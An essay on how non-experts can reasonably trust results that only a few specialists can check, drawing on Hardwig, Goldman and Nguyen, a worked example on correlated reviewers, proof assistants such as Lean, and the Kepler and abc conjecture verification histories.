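# Who gets trusted when only a few experts can check an AI result

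## How people decide whom to believe about results they cannot check

Some results are so long or technical that only a handful of people can tell whether they are right. These can include proofs in narrow branches of mathematics, attacks on encryption schemes, and judgements that an AI system is safe to release. Everyone else, including most scientists, has to decide whether to believe the few who have checked.

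Suppose a schoolteacher reads in the news that an AI system has proved a famous conjecture, and that nine mathematicians have checked the proof and found no errors. She cannot follow even the first page. She has never heard of the mathematicians and does not know who picked them, or whether each one read the whole proof or only the part closest to their own work. Should she believe that the conjecture has been proved?

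### Epistemic dependence

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) gave an influential argument that a layperson may reasonably believe a claim she cannot check. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, has none. Hardwig argued that if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, then B has good reasons to believe p. Epistemic dependence is believing something for good reason because other people have the evidence, even though you don't. B's reasons are odd because they support the claim that A knows what A is talking about but add nothing to the case for p itself.

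Hardwig thought this held even if B could never learn to do the inquiry and might not understand A's evidence. He gave his own belief in relativity as an example, since he had failed to master freshman calculus. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew. He reasonably found that conclusion absurd.

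Specialists also rely on results they cannot check in their own fields. Hardwig described a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered, and many of the authors could not have said how the team arrived at a given number in the article. He concluded that either people can know things "vicariously" or the community as a whole knows them and no single member does.

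However, when people take each other's word for a result, someone at the end of the chain must have the evidence. If none of the nine mathematicians read the sixth chapter of the proof, a hundred news reports of their verdict will not make up for the missing check.

Depending on experts also makes the teacher vulnerable to flaws in their character. Hardwig noted that bias and bad faith matter less among peers, who can test the argument and will catch the offender. A layperson can't do this, so she may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is hiding a mistake to protect his standing, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig allowed her almost no other grounds for refusal. In a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he made character central. He argued that the reliability of an expert's word depends on the expert's honesty, diligence and sense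 of his own limits, all of which a highly competent person can lack. He also called the layperson's trust at least partly blind.

### What a novice can go on

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that "blind" was too strong, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's case is better than a rival's. He considered what she could use when two experts disagree and she has no opinion in the field to judge them by. He listed five kinds of evidence, all of them fallible: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including degrees and other credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

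A novice can seldom judge the arguments directly, because assessing most of the premises takes specialist knowledge. But she can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warned that quickness and polish are much weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

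People who rely on credentials still have to judge the field that grants them. A doctorate certifies that established members of a field found the candidate's methods and beliefs acceptable, so it can be no more trustworthy than the field itself. Goldman pointed to Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, where credentials are common but Dawes found the expertise behind them very doubtful.

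Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, because a stake in the result also biases sincere people, and companies may choose to sponsor different studies. Evidence about interests doesn't help an outsider choose between two experts who both have a stake. The problem is worst when a whole field has one. Researchers competing for funds may habitually overstate the strength of their findings, especially to outsiders, and a second opinion from within the field then carries the same bias.

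Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Anyone in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 will be able to check a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse there that day, even if they could not have calculated it themselves. An astronomer whose predictions are repeatedly right earns the trust of people who cannot do the calculation, much as a mechanic earns trust when repairs work. But novices often cannot get at the record (a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses), and some fields never make predictions that novices can check.

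C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* distinguishes obvious fields from subtle ones. A field is obvious if an ordinary adult can judge some of its results, as with aeronautical engineering, where anyone can see that planes rarely crash. A field is subtle if it takes expertise to tell good work from bad. Nguyen suggests number theory as an example and admits that he could not distinguish a good proof in it from machine-generated nonsense. Outsiders still have some reason to trust experts in a subtle field if an obvious field relies on their work. For example, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and their reactors work. A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one, so only experts can recognise its experts.

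Nguyen's most likely examples of islands are morality and aesthetics, and he leaves open whether any field is completely cut off from outside tests. Mathematics as a whole surely is not, because engineering relies on so much of it. That reliance gives outsiders reason to trust the field, and through it the field's journals and professorships, but very little reason to trust a new proof of several hundred pages whose conclusion nobody has yet used. With such a proof, the teacher is at least in what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, where tests exist but are so obscure that the field works like an island for a time.

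Knowing a little about a subject doesn't guarantee that someone will choose good advisers. On a cognitive island, where it takes expertise to recognize an expert, people choose advisers based on what they already believe. Someone who starts with a mistake will therefore tend to choose advisers who share it, and those advisers will confirm it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that people can end up in one without being lazy or malicious.

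### Nine readers and one blind spot

What the teacher does have is agreement, since nine people told the same story. Its worth depends on how they came to tell it. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand of them add nothing to his word. Goldman put the point in terms of Bayes's rule, under which evidence should move someone's belief in a hypothesis H according to how much likelier that evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Say that expert X has already endorsed H. An endorsement from a second expert, Y, adds support only if

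P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false).

If the two sides are equal, Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, and the novice should count the pair as one witness. Y can pass this test without working in isolation. If Y reads X's reasons, looks for objections that X never considered and finds that they fail, Y's agreement gives the novice additional evidence.

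John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing to the contrary may assume that experts are independent and count how many hold each view. Goldman thought this too generous, because people in the same field have often learned from the same person. Other philosophers have since disputed his argument against counting experts, but an example with invented numbers can easily show the arithmetic behind it.

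Suppose that the proof contains a fatal error, and that each of the nine readers has a 0.3 chance of missing it. If they err independently, the chance that all nine miss it is 0.3^9, or about 2 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that they share one blind spot: a standard lemma, say, that all of them learned as students and none would think to question, and that happens to fail in this setting. If they share it, all nine miss the error. If they do not, they err independently as before. The chance that all nine miss the error is now

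0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^9,

which is about 1 in 10. That is some 5,000 times worse. More readers of the same kind cannot help, since the figure never drops below 10%, and two readers with no blind spot in common would do slightly better than the nine (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

A shared blind spot has just as large an effect on belief. Suppose the teacher at first thinks the proof is as likely to be wrong as right, and that readers always pass a correct proof. Nine independent approvals should make her 99.998% sure it is right. If there is a 10% chance that the readers share a blind spot, nine approvals should make her only about 91% sure, while a single approval from a reader who misses errors 30% of the time would make her 77% sure. The 10% is only an assumption, but independence can matter more than the number of readers even when the risk is smaller. With a 1% chance of a shared blind spot, all nine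 would still miss the error about 1 time in 100.

Many mathematicians will not build on a theorem whose proof they have not checked until several experts say they have checked it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) defends this habit by arguing that experts with different backgrounds and preferences check a proof in different ways, so each additional expert makes a surviving error less likely. This argument is weaker when the experts check the proof in similar ways.

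Readers can share an interest as well as a blind spot. If the company that announced the proof also chose the nine, pays them, or decides who will see its next result, their errors may all lean the same way for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Independence therefore depends on how unrelated a checker's mistakes are to other checkers' mistakes and to the interests of the party being checked. Capture happens when people whose job is to check a party come to serve its interests. People who rely on that party for access, income or standing can sincerely come to share its views, so capture can happen without bribery or even a conscious choice.

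### What a referee checks

The ordinary check in mathematics is refereeing. A journal editor asks a specialist, the referee, to judge whether a paper is correct and worth publishing. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Christian Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers, and the checking they described falls short of verifying every line. Usually one referee checks correctness, because editors think it wasteful to have two people do such laborious work, though major results and submissions to top journals may get more. A referee typically spends eight to ten hours on a paper, but some interviewees had spent 50, and one recalled doing nothing else for about six weeks.

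Referees rarely read line by line. They look for the outline of the argument, then closely examine the places where they know the difficulty must lie. They tend to pass over steps that look plausible. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper with care, found it excellent, and "simply believed the second part". Line Edslev Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, which Greiffenhagen summarises, similarly found that referees compare a result with what they already know and check in detail mainly what seems surprising or suspicious. They also go easier on authors with a good record, at least in the area where they earned it. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it allows shared blind spots to survive, since a step that seems routine to the author will often seem routine to the referee.

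Referees rarely find outright errors. More often they find a gap, a step they cannot follow, and the author can usually fill it. Nick Katz, one of the referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, kept sending Wiles questions that he answered easily, until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Wiles later repaired it with Richard Taylor. Katz had missed the flaw when he attended Wiles's lectures on the proof.

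Editors disagree about how thoroughly referees should check proofs. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, wrote to 27 editors, of whom 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered the question about checking proofs, six wanted the referee to check all of them in detail and five were content with some. One of the six added that in practice they were happy if the referee checked some. On average, the editors guessed that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. This is the opinion of very few people and no substitute for a count of errors caught and missed, but editors do read the referees' reports.

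In the same paper, Geist and his co-authors report a more encouraging result about how often referees agree, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Referees for one mathematical conference scored 0.78, while those for two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences averaged 0.13. But this was agreement about whether to accept a paper, which leaves open Goldman's question of whether the second referee would have objected to a false proof that the first one passed.

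Editors normally choose the referee, but they may have few candidates. One editor told Greiffenhagen that for some papers "maybe five people in the world" can read through all the details. Another, after receiving a strongly positive opinion on a paper's importance, would ask the author to name someone who had read it carefully and could promise that it was correct. The editor saw no harm in this, because correctness is objective, or very nearly so. That reasoning addresses concerns about favouritism better than concerns about independence, since a close colleague of the author may be honest and still have picked up the author's way of looking at the problem.

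Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author ultimately responsible for correctness, and valued refereeing because it "adds a bit of certainty". More certainty comes later if other mathematicians use the result and it holds up. Mistakes in a paper that nobody uses may never be corrected. Specialists may also never publish what they think of a result. One editor could not get anybody to give an opinion on a paper, and learned at a party that this was because people in the area doubted the result but had not yet found the mistake.

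### Proof assistants

Referees need judgement because published proofs leave so much out. Logicians have had a stricter definition of proof for about a century. The mathematics student Stepan Nesterov writes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) that David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B". Checking such a list takes patience but no insight. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit a paper in this form.

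A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, in which people write a proof as code so that a computer can check every step. Rewriting an ordinary statement and its proof in this way is called formalisation. The part of the assistant that does the checking is the kernel, which accepts or rejects each logical step. Its designers keep it small on purpose. The rest of the software can help to find a proof, and may contain bugs, but nothing counts as proved until the kernel has accepted it. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, in two lines:

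```
theorem small_sum : 17 + 18 = 35 :=
  rfl
```

The first line is the formal statement, the coded version of what somebody wants to prove. The second line is the proof. "rfl", short for reflexivity, means that the two sides are the same once Lean has worked them out. If 35 were changed to 36, Lean would reject the proof. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich uses this sum in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) to make the point that Lean will certify a theorem whether or not it is interesting.

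The teacher no longer has to trust that nine people followed the argument, because anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the check again. But the kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, not whether that statement expresses what people meant. For example, Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0, because by default it treats these figures as counting numbers, which have no negatives, and its subtraction for them stops at zero. The proof is valid, but a reader who took the line for ordinary arithmetic would misunderstand it. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, describes a larger version of the problem in Asterisk. When the company DeepMind used an AI system to translate ordinary proofs into Lean, some of the results were valid proofs of the wrong statements.

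Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, along with the definitions it rests on, and compare it with what the mathematicians meant. A long proof needs further checks. Comparing the statement with its intended meaning is usually far less work than refereeing the proof. Anyone can do it for 17 + 18 = 35, but for a theorem at the edge of research, the people able to do it may be the few who could have refereed the paper.

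## The Kepler conjecture: referees who could not finish

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture. Twelve referees spent years checking it and never finished. Their main difficulty was its heavy use of computers, which mathematicians had been arguing about since the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1970s. Hales responded to the unfinished review by organising a formal proof that software could check.

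### The four-colour theorem

The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Francis Guthrie found the problem in 1852 while colouring the counties of England, as Robin Wilson (2016) recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*. In 1879 the barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof. The proof stood for 11 years before anyone showed that it was wrong, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026).

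Kempe's proof contained a mistake, but his plan remained useful. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. He drew up a short list of local arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one. He then tried to show that a map containing any of these arrangements could be shrunk, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map would always extend to the original. If so, the smallest five-colour map couldn't contain any of the arrangements. Since every map contains at least one, no map would need five colours. The argument failed for one arrangement, a region with five neighbours.

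In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, made the plan work with a list of well over a thousand arrangements. Their computer ran for more than a thousand hours to confirm that each one could be shrunk in the required way, a check that nobody could repeat by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem rests partly on an experiment, and that anyone who accepts it has changed what "proof" means. He held that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody has surveyed the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Mathematicians believe the output because they believe the program was right and the machine ran it properly, much as a physicist trusts an instrument.

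Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems that the others can check. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check, and they start to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

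Paul Teller gave the best reply in *Computer Proof* (1980), where he argued that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people find out that something is one. In Teller's view, a chain of valid steps is a proof even if nobody can read all of it, and a computer is another way to check the steps. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on empirical assumptions, such as the assumption that their attention didn't lapse during a long calculation on paper.

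Surveyable proofs can be wrong too, as Kempe's was. Doron Zeilberger (2010) complained in *Opinion 112* that the *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, took years over Hales's computer proof but only a couple of months to accept a human proof by Daniel Biss that turned out to be seriously flawed.

I would put the balance this way if forced to choose: Teller is right about the meaning of "proof", but Tymoczko's practical point survives.

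 A mathematician who cannot survey a proof has to trust whoever wrote and ran the program.

Later work made the proof of the four-colour theorem easier to trust. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) note in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that a second team's proof needed fewer than 3,000 lines of code, and that Georges Gonthier built on it to produce a fully formal proof in the proof assistant Coq.

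### What Hales proved

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The pyramid fills π/√18 of the available space, or about 74%. To state this exactly, take balls of radius 1 and count the centres that lie inside a large sphere of radius r. The conjecture is that for every packing there is a constant c such that, whenever r is at least 1, the count is at most

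πr³/√18 + cr².

The large sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives the share of the space that the balls fill. The bound becomes π/√18 + c/r. The second term allows for balls at the edge and shrinks towards zero as the sphere grows.

The conjecture is hard to prove because a small cluster of balls can be packed more tightly than the pyramid. Each ball can be assigned the region of space closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. If that region is a regular dodecahedron, it is smaller than the region around a ball in the pyramid. Such clusters leave gaps when they meet, and a proof has to show that the gaps always waste more space than the clusters save.

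László Fejes Tóth set out a strategy in 1953 and was the first to suggest using a computer. Hales worked on the problem full time from 1994, joined by his student Sam Ferguson. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, describes the main steps:

1. He divided space into cells, chosen so that the conjecture would follow from a claim about one ball and the balls close to it.
2. He represented each cluster as a network, with a dot for each neighbouring ball and lines between certain pairs. Any cluster that beat the pyramid had to produce a network meeting a long list of conditions, which he called tame. A computer listed the tame networks, and the original list had 5,128 entries.
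3. The computer then tried to rule out each network by showing that no real balls could be arranged that way.

The third step loosened the problem until a computer could solve it quickly. A small example in the project's official account starts with two conditions, x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If we replace x² with y and keep only the fact that y is at least 4, then x + y must be at least 6, which contradicts x + y ≤ 3. Since even the looser conditions have no solution, the original ones have none either. The original proof needed about 100,000 calculations of this kind, known as linear programs.

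The proof also needed about a thousand inequalities involving angles and volumes. Computers round numbers, which could make a false inequality look true. Hales and Ferguson therefore used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. For example, π becomes the range from 3.14 to 3.15. If the top of the final range is below zero, the true value must also be below zero.

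### Four years of refereeing

The *Annals* asked Hales to submit the proof, which consisted of 250 pages of text and more than three gigabytes of code and data. Robert MacPherson, one of the editors, assigned a dozen referees, far more than usual. Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, led them from Budapest. The family connection shows how small the field was, though nothing suggests that it biased him.

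The referees held a seminar at Eötvös University over three years. They had to decide whether the programs did what the proof required, which rerunning them would not show. They reconstructed the reasoning, studied the logic behind the code, and tested particular claims. Hales and colleagues wrote in a 2009 paper that the referees gave only "a passing glance" to the more than 2,000 lines of Java that listed the tame networks.

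The authors had not made the proof easy to check. Hales's own code ran to more than 50,000 lines in several languages, and Ferguson had written a separate 137,000 lines. Comparing their results to catch bugs was a real safeguard. But according to the same 2009 paper, some calculations were difficult to find in the original code, and a reader who searched the website for one of them, CALC-821707685, would not find it. MacPherson had asked for a clearer manuscript, but the authors did not want to spend another year on it.

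The journal had hoped to verify the proof completely. "We failed," MacPherson said at a Royal Society meeting in 2004, which Rachel Thomas (2004) reported in *Welcome to the maths lab*. After four years, Fejes Tóth reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not certify it. According to Hales, the referees "became exhausted and quit".

The 99% figure was the chief referee's estimate of his own confidence, not the share of the proof the panel had checked or a measured error rate. The referees could vouch for the general approach and for the particular claims they had tested, all of which held up.

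Spot checks alone would not justify so much confidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of 1,000 inequalities is false and referees test 300 at random. They will miss the false one 70% of the time. A reader who began 90% sure that all the inequalities were true, and who thought at most one was false, should be only about 93% sure after 300 successful tests. Much of the panel's confidence therefore probably came from understanding why the method ought to work.

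The editors at first planned to print the proof with a note that they had been unable to check parts of it. According to Big Think, Edward Swart had suggested something similar for the four-colour theorem in 1980, a new category halfway between a conjecture and a theorem. The *Annals* eventually published an abridged version in 2005, and the detailed proof appeared in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* in 2006.

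The *Annals* also adopted a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, which is still posted on the journal's *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against error. One recommended safeguard is "surveyable" code, which an interested person can readily check. Thomas reported that the journal would treat computer proofs as more like experiments, which is close to what Tymoczko had argued 25 years earlier.

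### Flyspeck

Hales was frustrated by the delay and wanted to bypass the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the conjecture. The name comes from the initials FPK, for "Formal Proof of Kepler".

The team did most of the work in a proof assistant called HOL Light and used another, Isabelle, for the list of tame networks. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi divided up the lemmas. Contributors did not have to trust each other's mathematics, because the software checked every lemma.

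The team finished in 2014. Hales estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. Checking the main part takes about five hours on a laptop, but checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud service.

Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, report that they corrected hundreds of small errors during the formalization. The most significant was in the original argument for a result called the main estimate. Hales had considered only regions of a simple shape, but his argument that he could do so was incomplete, and repairing it took a substantial new argument. The referees had not caught this gap, even though it was in the written mathematics, which referees are supposed to be good at checking.

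The team also found a bug in the Java program that the referees had barely looked at. By luck, the original calculation never ran the faulty lines, so its output was correct. The same bug later caused an early draft of the revised proof to omit two networks.

Fejes Tóth was right to be 99% certain if he meant that the approach worked and any mistakes could be repaired, but not if he meant that every step was correct, because some steps were wrong. The foreword he wrote with Jeffrey Lagarias for the 2006 publication supports the first reading, since it refers to the reviewers' conviction of the proof's "essential correctness".

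Flyspeck produced a formal proof of the conjecture, but it did not settle the referees' question of whether the 1998 proof was free of further errors, because the team formalised a different proof. Hales first expanded the original text to nearly 600 pages. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide space, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it, with a shorter text and longer calculations. The 2015 account states that the original proof and its code remain unverified.

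### What was left to trust

After Flyspeck, people no longer had to trust a tired referee's judgement of a thousand inequalities, but they still had to trust several other things, most of them much smaller.

One was the formal statement, which the team kept short. They avoided the theory of volume by counting sphere centres, and they proved simple facts about their definitions, such as that the number they called pi is given by a familiar series for π. A mathematician can compare all this with Kepler's claim without knowing anything about tame networks.

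Readers also had to trust the software. HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long, and specialists have examined it closely. The team also replayed the main part of the proof in a separate system, HOL Zero. They thought it extremely unlikely that the software had accepted a false theorem by accident. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives some reason for caution about proof checkers in general, because it points to a bug in Lean that could have let through false results.

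According to Hales, the weakest link was between the two proof assistants, Isabelle and HOL Light. Isabelle had proved that the list of tame networks was complete, but HOL Light could not import the proof. Someone translated the statement by hand, and HOL Light accepted it as an assumption. An error in the translation could have left a gap that neither program would detect. Checking the translation took patience and knowledge of both systems but no expertise in sphere packing, because the translation involved no mathematical reasoning.

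Hales started the project to verify his own theorem, so he had an obvious stake in its success. He reports that at least three parties checked every part of the formal proof: the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Urban coauthored the 2015 paper, as did Mark Adams, who audited the project. The anonymous referee is therefore the only one of these checkers who was clearly an outsider.

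This matters less than it would have in 1999, because the files are public and outsiders can rerun them. The schoolteacher can't, so she still depends on other people's word. But those people can now tell her they repeated the entire check, which none of the twelve referees could say.

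## The abc conjecture: a published proof that specialists still dispute

Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released his proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, and a journal published it in 2021. Many specialists still think a step near the end is missing, while Mochizuki and his supporters think the critics have misread him. Number theorists disagree about how the argument is supposed to work, whereas the referees of the Kepler proof agreed with Hales on that, even though they never finished checking his proof.

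### The conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. The radical of the triple is the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the radical is 210, ten times c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the radical is only 30, because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so c is more than four times the radical.

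The conjecture says that triples like the second one are rare. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, gives the exact form: for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy

c > radical^(1+ε).

The triple 3 + 125 = 128 is an exception when ε is 0.4 but not when it is 0.5, since 30^1.4 is about 117 and 30^1.5 is about 164. Without ε, the claim would be false, because every triple in the family 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ would be an exception. The middle number is always divisible by 8, and the radical includes only one of those three factors of 2, so the radical is at most three quarters of 9ⁿ − 1, which is less than c.

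David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the conjecture in 1985. In Scientific American's *Proof Claimed for Deep Connection between Prime Numbers*, Dorian Goldfeld of Columbia University said that a proof would solve many famous problems at once, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem follows easily from a stronger version of the conjecture, in which c is always less than the square of the radical. If xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, the radical is at most xyz, which is less than z³. So zⁿ would be less than z⁶, and n could be at most 5. Mathematicians had proved the theorem for exponents 3, 4 and 5 long before Wiles proved it in full.

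### Four papers and their readers

Mochizuki called his method inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The four papers fill about 720 journal pages, rely on a large body of his earlier work, and use their own vocabulary, including "Hodge theaters", "log-shells", "prime-strips" and the "Θ-link". According to Project LANA (2026), an international team trying to check the theory with Lean, many outside experts could not tell where the key points of the argument lay or what they would have to check.

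Mochizuki's colleagues in Kyoto wrote surveys and ran seminars, and from 2015 Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford hosted workshops, but few people came away convinced. Ivan Fesenko, a supporter of the theory, estimated that between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth believed it was correct, according to *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of abc Conjecture*, Slashdot's excerpt of a 2018 Quanta report. The number theorist Brian Conrad said that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for the proof, and that nobody else would express confidence in it even off the record. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago observed that the doubters could not point to a definite error and were reluctant to say that the proof was wrong.

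O'Neil, a mathematician who blogs as mathbabe, had argued within three months of the announcement that this was Mochizuki's problem to solve. In her view, a person who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and they have no duty to decipher it. Mochizuki thought real progress in understanding IUT usually takes months of discussion. He may well be right, but then almost anyone qualified to judge the proof would first have to learn it from him or his colleagues.

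### The dispute over Corollary 3.12

The argument is about one result in the third paper, Corollary 3.12. Much simplified, the strategy begins by attaching a curve to each triple. Let h be a number that measures the size of the triple through this curve. Mochizuki wants to show that, for some whole number N of at least 2,

N × h ≤ h + C,

where C is comparatively small. Subtracting h from both sides gives h ≤ C/(N − 1), so h cannot be large, and a suitable bound of this kind yields the abc conjecture.

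Mochizuki's argument needs a number to be nearly as large as a multiple of itself, which seems odd. He takes two copies of ordinary arithmetic and joins them by the Θ-link, which matches the Nth power of a quantity in one copy with the quantity itself in the other. The link preserves only part of the structure of arithmetic, but if sizes could still be compared across it with a small error, the inequality would follow.

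LANA gives a toy example of such a link. It matches the whole numbers with polynomials whose coefficients are 0, 1 or 2, where 1 + 2 counts as 0, by pairing primes with polynomials that cannot be factorised. Multiplication then works the same way on both sides, but addition does not. For example, 1 + 1 is prime in the whole numbers, but in these polynomials it equals −1, which is not prime. Greatest common divisors carry over because they depend only on multiplication. The question in IUT is whether a calculation of size can carry over in a similar way.

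The procedure in Theorem 3.11 is meant to do this, but with some vagueness, so it produces a range of possible answers. Corollary 3.12 states that the true size lies within this range and so cannot exceed its upper limit. Mochizuki reasons that this holds because the procedure and the direct calculation are "two tautologically equivalent ways" to compute the same number.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing this step with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix (2018), in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, concluded that there was no proof. They drew a hexagon with copies of the real number line at its corners and followed the two routes from top to bottom. One route leaves lengths unchanged, while the other multiplies them by the average of 1², 2², 3² and so on, up to a limit that depends on the set-up.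 With five terms, the average is 11. For the two routes to agree, one has to be corrected, and the correction is so large that it makes the inequality useless. In the simplified form above, it would leave something like h ≤ h + C, which is true of every number.

Their strongest objection concerns why Mochizuki needs separate copies at all. Scholze has pointed to Mochizuki's own theorem that an algebraic object called the fundamental group completely determines any curve of the kind IUT uses. Replacing the curve with its group therefore loses no information. If so, it is hard to see how labelled copies of the same data could allow a comparison that one copy does not.

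Mochizuki agrees that the hexagon is inconsistent but denies that it represents his argument. He says Scholze and Stix produced the inconsistency by treating objects that the theory keeps distinct as the same. His *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory* compares line segments with loops. The two ends of a segment are interchangeable as points, but treating them as a single point turns the segment into a loop and erases the order of the ends. Mochizuki holds that the labels on the copies matter in the same way.

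LANA's members agree that the hexagon fails and that repairing it would ruin the inequality. But they read Mochizuki as comparing two quantities on the same side of the Θ-link, so the failure does not by itself refute him. They also note that Scholze and Stix left out some of the data he relies on. His argument instead needs a proof that two constructions, one direct and one through the procedure, agree for some suitable choice of data. LANA considers this "not manifestly false" but has no proof of it. On this reading, Scholze and Stix were right that a step is missing, but they did not show that nobody could supply it.

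### Publication in Kyoto

Mochizuki had submitted the papers in 2012 to *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, the journal of his own institute, RIMS. He was the journal's chief editor. It accepted the papers seven and a half years later, on 5 February 2020, and published them in 2021 as a special issue.

The journal said that Mochizuki had no part in the decision and that a special committee, led by two other RIMS professors, Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, handled the papers. Recusal stops an author from choosing his own referees or accepting his own work. It does less to address his colleagues' loyalties or the shortage of referees who had not learned the theory from him. Because the referees are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how independent they were.

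Many outsiders were unimpressed. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia and has blogged about the dispute, wrote in *Latest on abc* (2020) that it was unheard of for a major journal to publish such a proof while experts stood by a public statement that it was flawed. Scholze said his judgement had not changed. The online reference nLab still lists Corollary 3.12 as a conjecture.

Readers can normally take publication to mean that specialists have no outstanding objection. In this case the objection had been public for two years, and publication shows only that some unnamed referees and a committee in Kyoto thought Mochizuki had answered it. I give that some weight, but much less than acceptance by a journal with no connection to him.

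### Joshi's proof

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, disagrees with both sides. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that the proof needs many distinct versions of a certain arithmetic structure, and that Mochizuki never properly showed that more than one exists. He credits Scholze and Stix with recognising the problem but thinks they were wrong to conclude that many versions cannot exist. In a paper he described as a work in progress, Joshi (2024) claimed to construct the missing structures and complete the proof of abc.

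Neither side has welcomed Joshi's work. In an earlier report on the controversy, he complains that both have been slow to acknowledge it publicly, that Mochizuki rejected it in colourful language, and that many specialists have kept their distance. He says he has suffered substantial professional harm. LANA mentions that critics have also published objections to attempts like his to reformulate the theory.

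Other specialists' silence is weak evidence against Joshi's proof, because they may be avoiding a bitter dispute for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. But the proof still lacks the independent endorsements that would give a layperson a reason to believe it. Joshi also has a stake in criticizing Mochizuki's proof, since nobody would need Joshi's completion if the original were complete.

### What a layperson could use

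Suppose the schoolteacher goes through Goldman's five kinds of evidence. Credentials don't help her much, because Scholze has a Fields Medal and Mochizuki is a professor at one of the world's best-known mathematical institutes. Track records don't help much either, because both men had proved major theorems that their colleagues accepted. She also can't wait to see whether the theory makes correct predictions. A counterexample to the abc conjecture would show that the proof is wrong, but the proof could still be faulty even if the conjecture held in every case anyone tested.

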